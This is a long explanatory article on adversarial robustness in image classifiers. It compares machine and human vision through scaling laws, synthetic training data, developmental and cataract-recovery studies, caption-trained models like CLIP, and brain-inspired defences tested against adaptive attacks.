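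CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), so a smooth fit would take about 154 million parameters. The networks in the largest study of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, so some were too small by this standard. But photographs don't vary freely in all 3,072 directions, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. Salvatore and colleagues put the dimension of photographs within one class at about 20, which would reduce the requirement to about 1 million parameters. All the networks in Bartoldson's study were larger than that, and none was close to fully robust.

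The choice of dimension matters just as much for ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that a robust ImageNet network might need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robust ones at the time had about a billion. They assumed 14 million pictures and an effective dimension about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would give 560 million parameters. In addition, robust networks usually train on a part of ImageNet with only 1.3 million pictures. Bubeck and Sellke call the whole comparison highly speculative. One reason for caution is that a class whose pictures vary little in size can behave as if it had more dimensions.

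The law also assumes that concentration of measure holds for the pictures. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The original law uses squared error, though according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended it to common classification losses. Most importantly, a large network is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient, because ordinary training can fill a network of any size with fragile patterns.

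Network size has not been the main obstacle to robustness on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%. The previous record was 70.69%, set by a network with 267 million parameters. Both took the same amount of computation to train, but the smaller network did better because it was trained on more pictures.

### What more pictures have bought

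Most of the extra pictures now come from diffusion models. Huang and colleagues describe how Wang and colleagues use a diffusion model to generate millions of new CIFAR-10 pictures for adversarial training. The table shows each network's number of layers, relative width and robust accuracy under L∞ attacks of size 8/255. All the networks are of the same general type.

| Synthetic pictures | Layers, width | Unaltered | Under attack |
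|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34, 10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 28, 10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 28, 10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 70, 16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | 94, 16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row shows the network by Bartoldson and colleagues that still holds the record. Only part of the improvement comes from the pictures, since the networks in the lower rows also trained for longer and the last two are larger. But the first 20 million pictures raised robust accuracy by 12 points without a larger network.

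This gain is odd because Wang and colleagues' diffusion model had learned from the CIFAR-10 photographs, so its pictures contain no new information about the objects they show. The original 50,000 photographs must therefore have held more information about robust classification than adversarial training had extracted. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly. That may be true of the training method they used, but the table suggests that a learner with better assumptions about how pictures vary can get further with the same photographs.

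When Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to imitate a diffusion model's internal features, its robust accuracy rose by 2.4 points without synthetic pictures in the training data, but by only about half a point with 20 million of them. The features and the pictures probably help in some of the same ways.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the results with formulas such as

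L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss under attack combined with the loss on unaltered pictures, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results, and some of these constants depend on picture quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. The formula predicts a robust accuracy of only about 90%, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality.

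Getting there would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Training the record holder took somewhat more than 10²¹ calculations. The forecast therefore extends the curve to several hundred million times more computation, so the 90% is a rough guide at best. A safer conclusion is that adding pictures and parameters alone is a very slow way to make further progress.

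### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the networks are missing something, or that some of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To find out, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had got wrong, and got about 64% of them right on average. If people got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

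The researchers also gave the pictures to GPT-4, a general-purpose model that can describe images, and it classified 44% of them correctly. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like another animal or object. The rest showed nothing clear. In pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a horse look like something else.

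Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Faults in the test therefore explain part of the apparent failure of networks, but a gap of about 17 points remains.

The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and it assumes that nobody would misclassify a picture the network got right. The three also misclassified some of the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so some of their errors come from small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. The altered pictures also all came from attacks on one network. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments with people suggest that attacks on a more robust network might turn more of the pictures into pictures of something else.

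### Counting what a child has seen

If people were robust because of the number of pictures they have seen, young children should be noticeably less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then pointed to one of 16 icons. Some pictures had up to 35% of their pixels replaced with black or white dots, and others had smeared, displaced detail.

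Children aged 4 to 6 recognised fewer pictures than adults, but distortion reduced their accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Much of their disadvantage came from particular categories. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but were almost as good as adults with cars and aeroplanes. Older participants seem to have learned more categories through experience without becoming much more robust to distortion. Even the youngest group did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

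To estimate how many pictures a child has seen, Huber and colleagues multiplied waking time by the rate of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. People make about 2.6 fixations per second at the age of 4 to 6 and 3.4 as adults. By this estimate, a 13- to 15-year-old has seen 779 million pictures. The network whose accuracy on distorted pictures came closest to this age group's, at about 65%, had processed 7.2 billion pictures during training. Counting every fixation as a new picture gives a high estimate, because people often look at the same scene for a long time. At one new picture a minute, the teenager's total would be about 4 million.

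None of these distortions was an attack, and nobody has measured how children respond to adversarial images. But the count of fixations still allows a useful comparison with adversarially trained networks. The record holder on CIFAR-10 processed 500 million training pictures, not far short of the number of fixations a teenager has made. Adversarial training altered those pictures to be as misleading as possible, which doesn't happen to what children see. The network also had a far simpler task than a child does, yet it is still far from fully robust. Very large collections of ordinary pictures don't solve the problem either. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP is also vulnerable, despite its massive training collection.

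This evidence suggests that people have seen fewer distinct pictures than machines have, so seeing more pictures probably doesn't explain why people are more robust. The main weakness in the argument is that the youngest participants were already four and had made well over 100 million fixations, so the study cannot show how much experience children need to become robust in the first place. Huber and colleagues also mention two things the count leaves out. Evolution may have given children useful assumptions about how objects look and behave, and the brain may turn memories into extra training material during sleep. The second idea is speculative, but the first would give children an advantage like the one that rounding gives in Schmidt and colleagues' second problem.

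The images a child sees also differ in kind from those used to train networks. Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that toddlers see a small number of objects very often. A child who watches one cup from many angles and in changing light can learn which changes leave it the same cup. A thousand photographs of different cups contain less information about this. But today's networks don't benefit as much from a child's kind of visual experience. Huber and colleagues cite one study in which networks learned useful features from a child's-eye video, and another that estimated networks would need millions of years of natural visual experience to match human recognition.

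### Training that starts with an infant's eyesight

People also begin learning from very poor images, since a newborn's vision is blurred, low in contrast and almost without colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gave networks a similar start. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and degraded the training photographs to match. In their main version, the network's simulated age increased by two months with each pass through the photographs. They tested the networks only on sharp, full-colour pictures.

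The program blurs each picture and mixes it with a grey copy, both less and less as the network gets older. To reduce contrast, it splits the picture into waves, from broad gradations of light to fine detail, and deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the strongest wave in the picture, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. A young network therefore receives images without faint patterns, whether coarse or fine.

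Under the strongest attacks that Lu and colleagues report, this training raised accuracy from 11% to 39% for projected gradient descent and from 17% to 40% for the one-step fast gradient sign method. The ordinary and the degraded training used the same photographs, so the improvement cannot come from seeing more objects.

Among networks trained with only one of the three limitations, those trained with low contrast became the most robust to attacks and to most other distortions. Low contrast also increased shape bias more than either other limitation alone, from 34% to 73%. Blur alone raised it only to 41%, and all three limitations together raised it to 85%. This fits the idea that ordinary networks depend on non-robust features. If many of these features are faint, a network that cannot detect them early in training has to learn other ways to tell the classes apart. It could still learn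 the faint patterns later, when the pictures become clear, and its remaining errors suggest that it learns some of them.

The order of the pictures also matters, at least for shape. When Lu and colleagues used the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network's shape bias was lower. They also point to children born with cataracts that were later removed, who can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image fit together. These children missed the usual gradual development of vision, but also most early vision of any kind, so their difficulties don't show that a blurred start is itself useful.

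The attack that left an ordinary network with 11% accuracy was probably weaker than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, since ordinary networks normally score close to 0% under the standard attacks. The 39% is therefore not comparable with the robust accuracies there, and a stronger attack might reduce it considerably. Lu and colleagues also count random noise as an attack, although it involves no search for changes that fool the network.

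Adversarially trained networks, tested for comparison, did well against gradient attacks, while the networks with an infant's start were typically better with noise, blur and bad weather and took less than a quarter of the computing time. An infant's start looks like a way to make a network less dependent on faint patterns with relatively little computing, but there is no sign yet that it can replace training on the attacks themselves.

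## Learning from language, touch, sound and movement

Many people suspect that human recognition is stable because it draws on several senses. A child who watches a cat also strokes it, hears it purr, walks round it and learns what other people call it, whereas a classifier gets only a still picture and a label.

If the other senses help explain why people still recognise altered images that fool classifiers, it must be through past learning. Touch, sound and movement might have shaped what people learned to see years earlier, so that sight alone now gives a stable answer. They cannot be correcting vision at the moment of recognition, as touch does when somebody picks up a wax apple and finds that it isn't fruit, because an altered photograph is shown as a flat picture on a screen, which makes no sound and feels like glass.

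Touch would also have to teach people something general about how to look at objects, including kinds they have never touched. Few people have touched a panda, but people easily recognise the one in the famous altered photograph.

### What touch could teach vision

The imaginary cats and dogs used to illustrate non-robust features also show how this could work. A classifier trained on their labels relies mostly on a faint pixel pattern and much less on ear shape, which averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack that shifts both measurements by 0.25 therefore makes the classifier label an average cat as a dog with near certainty.

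Now suppose that the program has to predict from the same picture how the animal's ear will feel. Suppose also that three-quarters of the variance in measured ear shape within a class is real, and the rest is visual error. The best prediction is then

0.75 · e + 0.25 · c

Here e is the visual measurement of the ear, and c is how likely each class is given both measurements, from −1 (certainly a dog) to +1 (certainly a cat). For an average cat, the prediction is 1. Under the same attack, e falls to 0.75 and c to almost −1, which gives a prediction of 0.31. The predicted ear is less typical of a cat, but still closer to a cat's than to a dog's. The prediction still depends mostly on the ear measurement because the faint pattern carries information about the class but not about this particular ear.

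Touch, or any other sense, should help only where it supplies detail that the fragile patterns don't predict. If touch provides only "cat-like" or "dog-like", it is just another label, and the faint pattern predicts it as well as before. Training the program afterwards to name the animal could also undo the benefit, since relying on the pattern would again lower the loss.

### People who see for the first time

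People who were born blind and gain sight late have years of experience with touch, sound and language, but none with seeing. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* describes a programme in India that treats curable blindness and studies how the patients' vision develops. Three centuries ago, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a blind person who knew a shape by touch would recognise it by sight alone after gaining sight. The programme's researchers tested this question.

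Five patients aged 8 to 17 took part within 48 hours of the operation on their first eye. They felt or saw a block from a children's set of shapes, then picked it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used touch both times, and 92% when they used sight both times. But when they had felt the block and had to pick it out by sight, they were right only 58% of the time, which is close to guessing. Three of them later took the test again with new shapes and did much better, in one case after only five days, although nobody had trained them in between.

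Schwenkler (2012) objects in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects* that the patients may not have seen the shapes well enough to compare them with anything. Their good score with sight alone does not rule this out, because a person can match two views of the same block by a patch of light or a corner without seeing its whole shape.

*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with a more positive result. It tested two boys in Ethiopia who had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Four and five days after surgery, each boy matched a felt shape to a seen one in nine out of ten trials, a score that guessing would produce about 1% of the time. The boys were also accurate when matching the felt shape to a flat figure on a computer screen, although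 they could not yet combine the views from their two eyes to see depth. The sample is very small, and the results need not conflict with those from India, where patients had also improved within days.

Years of handling objects evidently do not prepare a person to recognise them at first sight. If touch makes vision more stable, it probably does so while a person is learning to see. These experiments cannot show whether touch has this effect, because the patients only had to match clearly different shapes, and nobody tested whether slightly altering a picture changed their answers.

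### What late-sighted people recognise

People who gain sight late can learn to recognise many things despite large changes in appearance. A woman in India who had been blind until she was 12 was tested about twenty years later, and she correctly matched shapes in 24 of 26 displays where the size, colour, orientation or lighting had changed. *Biological Action Identification Does Not Require Early Visual Input for Development* reports that people treated for cataracts they were born with identified human actions from movement with an average accuracy of 85%. Some had gone without clear vision for up to 18 years.

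Project Prakash patients who had seen almost no patterns before surgery got better at telling individual flowers and bicycles apart over three or more years, but they did not get better at telling faces apart. They had heard and touched people all their lives, so experience with the other senses did not make up for the missing years of vision.

Movement seems to help more. *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* describes three newly sighted people who struggled to divide a picture into objects. Cues that most people use without thinking, such as a line continuing smoothly behind an obstacle, hardly helped them. When an object moved, they could see which parts belonged together, and this also helped them form representations for recognising objects in still pictures. Movement may therefore teach people to interpret still photographs. But this movement is visual, so a network could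 learn from it through video, without touch or sound.

Animal experiments allow a more controlled comparison. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, researchers raised newly hatched chicks in chambers without any real objects. Each chick saw a single virtual object turning on a screen. Chicks that saw an object with a surface recognised it later, although they could never have touched it or heard its name. The chicks did not recognise line drawings of the objects. A useful kind of recognition can thus develop from moving pictures alone. The experiment does not show whether this recognition would withstand an adversarial attack, because a line drawing changes an image greatly, while an adversarial perturbation is tiny.

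### Recognition without colour

In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2024) tested whether ten children who had gained sight late could still recognise objects in pictures when the colour was removed. These children recognised markedly fewer objects in black and white than in colour, while children of the same age with normal sight did equally well with both.

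The proposed explanation is that newborns, who see little colour, have to learn to recognise things by differences in brightness. The late-sighted children saw rich colour from the start and may have come to depend on it. *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, by MIT News, reports a similar effect in AlexNet networks. A network trained on grey pictures first and colour pictures later could recognise both, while one trained only on colour did poorly on grey pictures. A network trained on colour first and grey later did worse on grey pictures than the one that started with grey.

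The finding about the children is in dispute. Some of the children with normal sight got almost everything right, so colour could raise their scores only slightly. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the same answers using log odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 95% then counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. On this scale, the difference between the two groups disappeared. The data were 3 to 33 times as probable if colour helped both groups equally as if it helped one group more.

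A referee was not convinced that log odds are the better scale, and Wallis and Martin agree that the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. If the original finding is right, it counts against the multisensory hypothesis. The late-sighted children had touched, heard and named objects for years, yet their recognition was less stable than other children's, apparently because of what they had first seen.

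### Learning from captions

In machines, the effects of language are easier to separate from those of pictures. CLIP, the model whose "bedroom" images had as many dimensions as its gibberish ones, learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the web. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity s between a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists.

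During training, CLIP receives a large batch of pictures together with their captions, and has to work out which caption belongs to which picture. For picture i, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP adds a second loss of the same kind that matches each caption to its picture. To classify a photograph, a program compares it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the most similar.

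This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with captions in place of classes, so it rewards fragile patterns in the same way. Still, matching an image to its caption can require more information than assigning it a label. If a batch contains two cats, one on a sofa and one in a tree, CLIP can't tell their captions apart by the word "cat" alone and has to use the surroundings as well. But like touch in the imaginary example, captions can help only if they contain such detail.

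### Stable under natural changes

CLIP became known for its stability under natural shifts, such as sketches, paintings, and everyday objects photographed from odd angles or against unusual backgrounds. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, its models reduced the usual loss of accuracy under such shifts by up to 75%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes a large version of CLIP as the first model of its kind to be about as stable as people across many of these shifts, though with some loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself.

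More accurate models usually also do better on shifted pictures, so researchers measure how far a model exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy of a typical ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy as the model being tested. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points and CLIP loses about 6. A typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 63% on ImageNetV2. If CLIP had the same ordinary accuracy, it would score about 69%, so ρ, the difference between the two scores, would be about 6 points.

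Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested whether learning from language explains CLIP's robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr. One picture of a payphone, for example, was titled "A Phone Call at Night". They then used the same photographs to train two networks with the same design for processing pictures, one on these texts by CLIP's method and the other on the ordinary class labels.

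The networks trained on captions were no more stable under natural shifts than ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy. In a second experiment, with about 15 million captioned pictures, Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the pictures alone. They then searched the captions for class names and used the matches as labels. The resulting accuracy was similar to that of CLIP's method, although they used no language model. Stability improved substantially only when the researchers trained the networks on different pictures.

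In their view, language therefore helps indirectly. Pictures on the web come with captions, so nobody has to label them by hand, and the training collection can be far more varied. The size of the collection does not explain the gains either, since training on a random part of it lowers accuracy but leaves ρ unchanged.

The experiment with identical pictures has limits. The best network trained on captions classified only 31.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and language might contribute more to a stronger model. The text for 94% of the photographs contained the name of the class, so much of the information it supplied was already in the label. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* argues that captions matter, and points out that CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its loss, its pictures and its use of language, which makes the effects of each hard to separate. But the debate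 concerns natural shifts, and Fang and colleagues explicitly exclude pictures altered to reduce a model's accuracy.

### Fragile under attack

Salvatore and colleagues point out that CLIP's stability under natural shifts does not extend to adversarial images. It can perform almost as well as people when a photograph becomes a sketch, but fail when a photograph changes too slightly for people to see.

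One reason may be that the similarities fall in a narrow range. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple description, and pure static scores about 0.25. Because CLIP's τ is about 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between two descriptions makes one about 150 (e⁵) times as probable as the other. An attacker therefore only needs to change the similarities by a few hundredths to reverse an answer. Salvatore and colleagues' search, starting from static, raised them by more than 0.3.

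Captions also brought a new weakness. In a demonstration by OpenAI, the company that built CLIP, the model classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. Web pictures that contain a word often have captions with the same word, so reading the word is a good way to find the right caption during training. People read the label too, but they know that labels can be wrong. Anyone can see the change, so this is not an adversarial image in the narrow sense, but it shows that training a model on another kind of data can also create new ways to mislead it.

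Adversarial training has made CLIP's picture network considerably harder to fool, though it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures. CLIP needed the same remedy as ordinary classifiers, which is further evidence that learning from captions alone does not make a network robust.

Large vision–language models, which can answer questions about pictures, learn from even more text. Many of them use an image network like CLIP's, so an attack on that network may also work on the whole system. In Bartoldson and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 did worse than people on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool classifiers, although it had learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

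Evidence from monkeys, which have no words for what they see, also suggests that robustness does not require language. In the recordings that encouraged Gaziv and colleagues, single monkey neurons were only about as sensitive to tiny perturbations as units in adversarially trained networks. Human language may add something, but a good part of the difference between brains and ordinary networks seems to exist without it.

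### Adding sound, depth and touch

Other models extend CLIP's method to more senses. ImageBind, from Meta, relates pictures to text, sound, depth, heat and readings from motion sensors. It gives a recording of barking and a photograph of a dog similar lists of numbers. Its inputs seem closer to a child's experience than CLIP's, but sound and depth had no influence on how it processes pictures, because Meta took the picture network from a trained CLIP model and kept it fixed while training the networks for the other senses. A perturbation that misleads the original picture network would produce the same wrong list of numbers in ImageBind.

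A model could also use the other senses to train its picture network. The example of the imaginary cats and dogs suggests that the result would depend on how detailed the signals are. Barking mostly reveals that there is a dog, so it is little better than a label. Depth and touch give the shape of the particular object in front of the sensor, which faint pixel patterns are less likely to predict. Depth and touch are therefore more promising than sound or short captions, although training would still reinforce any fragile pattern that did predict them.

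Combining senses when the model makes its decision is a different kind of defence. A robot that can feel an object has a second measurement that an attacker can't alter by changing only the picture. This may be useful in practice, but it doesn't explain why people recognise an altered photograph on a screen.

### Movement and time

Learning from movement might seem a more direct remedy. When a cat turns its head, the light reaching millions of cells in a viewer's eye changes, but the cat is still the same cat. A network trained on video could learn to give similar answers for successive frames, and so to ignore changes that do not affect what an object is.

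Training on video may not be enough to prevent these attacks. Suppose a linear score for pictures of 3,072 values has its weights spread evenly over all directions of change. Suppose also that training on video removes the score's response to 20 of those directions, about the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured for photographs within a class. The length of the weight vector is then multiplied by √(3,052/3,072), so an attack with a fixed L2 budget can still move the score 99.7% as far as before. Even if training removed the response to 1,000 directions, the attack could move the score 82% as far.

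Adversarial perturbations can change a picture in directions in which natural movement hardly changes it. Tanay and Griffin's account describes this problem of thin directions, and watching more movement does not by itself solve it. Real networks are not linear, so learning from movement could have wider effects, such as teaching a network which parts belong to one object. This is plausible because movement helped the newly sighted patients learn to interpret still pictures.

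Brains also use what they have just seen. Gubailovsky (2026), in an article for the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes experiments with people, macaques and popular AI models on illusions that depend on the preceding picture. For example, someone who stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it sees the rocks drift upwards. Activity in the macaques' brains matched such illusions, while the models responded only to the current picture. The experiments show that the models lack a process that brains have, but they did not test whether that process, which causes these illusions, also protects against adversarial images.

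The Thousand Brains Project develops programs that learn an object by moving a sensor over it and storing what the sensor detects at each position. To recognise the object later, the program combines several observations and checks whether they fit together in space. If a perturbation misleads the program at one position, that observation might conflict with what the sensor detects at the next.

That is a reasonable hope, but it needs to be tested against attacks designed to defeat such systems. A standard perturbation budget applies to one still picture, while a system that moves may receive hundreds of views, so a fair test would have to specify whether the attacker may change the object's surface, every sensor reading, or only one view. Attackers could try to average the gradient over many positions, as they already do with random noise. Some adversarial images still fool classifiers after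 being printed and photographed, which shows that a change of view does not always stop an attack.

No model has yet had anything like a child's combined experience of seeing, touching, hearing, moving and talking, so the strongest version of the multisensory hypothesis remains untested. A useful first step would be to adapt the design that Fang and colleagues used for captions, by training the same network on the same pictures with and without matching records of touch or movement, then attacking both versions with the full perturbation budget. If the records improved robust accuracy, a further control could pair each picture with the record of a different object from the same class. Any benefit that remained would come from the class alone, which a label could have supplied.

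## What the eye and the brain do differently

People may resist being fooled by altered images partly because of how they see, rather than because of anything they have learned. The retina samples a picture unevenly, the primary visual cortex (V1) breaks it down into edges and stripes, and later areas combine these into larger patterns. The last area in this chain, the inferior temporal cortex (IT), responds to complex features of objects, faces and hands. If one of these stages weakens the effect of small changes to an image, a network with a copy of that stage should be harder to fool. Researchers have built several such networks, which did well in their first tests, but stronger attacks removed much of the protection.

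### Blurred edges and moving eyes

The human eye can resolve details of about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) at the centre of gaze, but only about 100 arcminutes at the edge of vision. The eye also makes small involuntary jumps of 2 to 100 arcminutes, so even the smallest jump moves the image by more than the finest visible detail. The usual explanation is that these jumps keep the image from fading. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain judges an object from a stream of shifted and differently blurred images.

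Blur weakens a perturbation that varies randomly from pixel to pixel. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 4 by 4 averages blocks of 64 pixels, which reduces random changes of 8/255 to about 1/255. But an attacker who knows about the blur can still use coarser patterns, changing every pixel in a block by the same amount, because averaging does not reduce such a change.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave their classifier four copies of each picture at once, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and then enlarged again. They also added random noise to each copy, shifted it by up to three pixels, and slightly changed its contrast and colour.

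Their second idea was to use the network's intermediate layers, which mostly still indicated a dog when an attack made the network label the dog as a car. The researchers attached a small classifier to each of many layers and combined the answers with a rule they call CrossMax, which prevents a single layer that an attack has made extremely confident from overriding the others. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then finds each class's highest resulting score across the layers and subtracts it from all of that class's scores. In the released code, a class's final score is its third-highest score after both steps.

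Without adversarial training, this classifier reportedly reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the best adversarially trained networks, and about 48% on CIFAR-100. When the researchers changed an image to raise the score of a class, the image also began to look like that class to people. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will also be robust.

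### What stronger attacks found

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the released code and attacked it on 100 test pictures from each collection. Each row from the fourth onwards adds something to the attack above it:

| Attack (L∞ budget 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
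| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made against a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness because of gradient masking, in which following the gradient does not lead to adversarial images even though they exist nearby. CrossMax was one cause. It takes each class's final score from a single layer, so the gradient reflects only a few of the layers, and it soon becomes inaccurate because a small change to the image can switch the choice to another layer. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, so that every layer contributed to the gradient. They then used the images produced by attacking this modified classifier against the original.

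Noise was the other cause, as in the classifier built on a diffusion model's features. Averaging the gradient over 100 runs reduces the error from noise to about a tenth. The noise has a strength of 0.1, about three times the perturbation budget, but it offers less protection than that ratio suggests. In a linear score over 3,072 values with weights of equal size, the perturbation has about 17 times the typical effect of the noise.

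Zhang and colleagues showed that the problem could have been detected in advance. They retrained the classifier's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial image nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found such an image only 60% of the time, so its failure to find one on the real classifier was poor evidence that the classifier was robust.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, which reported that the defence's accuracy was near zero, also contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that their program measured the budget in each round from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. After 20 rounds, a pixel value could have moved by 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from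 their corrected attack. In Fort's own preliminary test, a stronger version of the classifier had a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks change what a picture shows. At a lecture, he showed an altered house that the classifier labelled a road and an altered sea that it labelled a mountain. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list, agreed with the classifier. Two pictures are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the perturbations made sense to people. Meaningful gradients are common in robust networks but don't guarantee robustness. The classifier's gradients look meaningful, yet it withstands the attack on only about one CIFAR-10 picture in nine.

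Other randomised defences have failed in the same way. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks via Fully Convolutional* (2024) describes combinations of networks that nearly match the best scores on AutoAttack but lose almost all their accuracy under attacks adapted to them.

The eye may still protect people in ways that this classifier did not reproduce. But noise and unusable gradients also make it hard to find the perturbation that would most mislead a brain, so people could look more robust than they are, as the classifier did.

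### A first layer modelled on the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 ImageNet networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The better a network's units predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate the network was on images altered very slightly to fool it. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

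The researchers then replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of V1. It has 512 filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, in proportions taken from measurements of real neurons. Half the filters imitate "simple cells", which respond only if the stripes are in the right position. The other half imitate "complex cells", which tolerate small shifts. Finally, the model adds noise, because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same image. Apart from a change of scale, the noisy response is

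r = z + √z · g

Here z is the average number of electrical pulses, or spikes, and g is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. The model uses an average response of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.57. The noise in a single unit is therefore larger than its average response, so later layers have to combine many units to get a reliable signal.

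Such noise makes the network's responses to an original picture and its altered version overlap, which *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) confirmed by measuring the responses. It also makes different unaltered pictures harder to tell apart, so the more robust network loses some accuracy on them.

In Dapello and colleagues' tests, the V1 model raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under attack from 16.4% to 51.1%, almost equal to the 52.3% of an adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 75.6% to 71.7%, compared with 62.4% for the adversarially trained network. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points. More than half of the benefit remained when the researchers trained with noise but switched it off for the attack and the test, so it did not come only from hidden gradients. Training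 with noise had evidently made the later layers rely on more robust patterns.

These attacks were very weak, however. The largest L∞ change was 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 model in front of a small CIFAR-10 network and used the standard budget of 8/255. They also tried wavelets, standard mathematical filters that nobody had fitted to a brain:

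| Network | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

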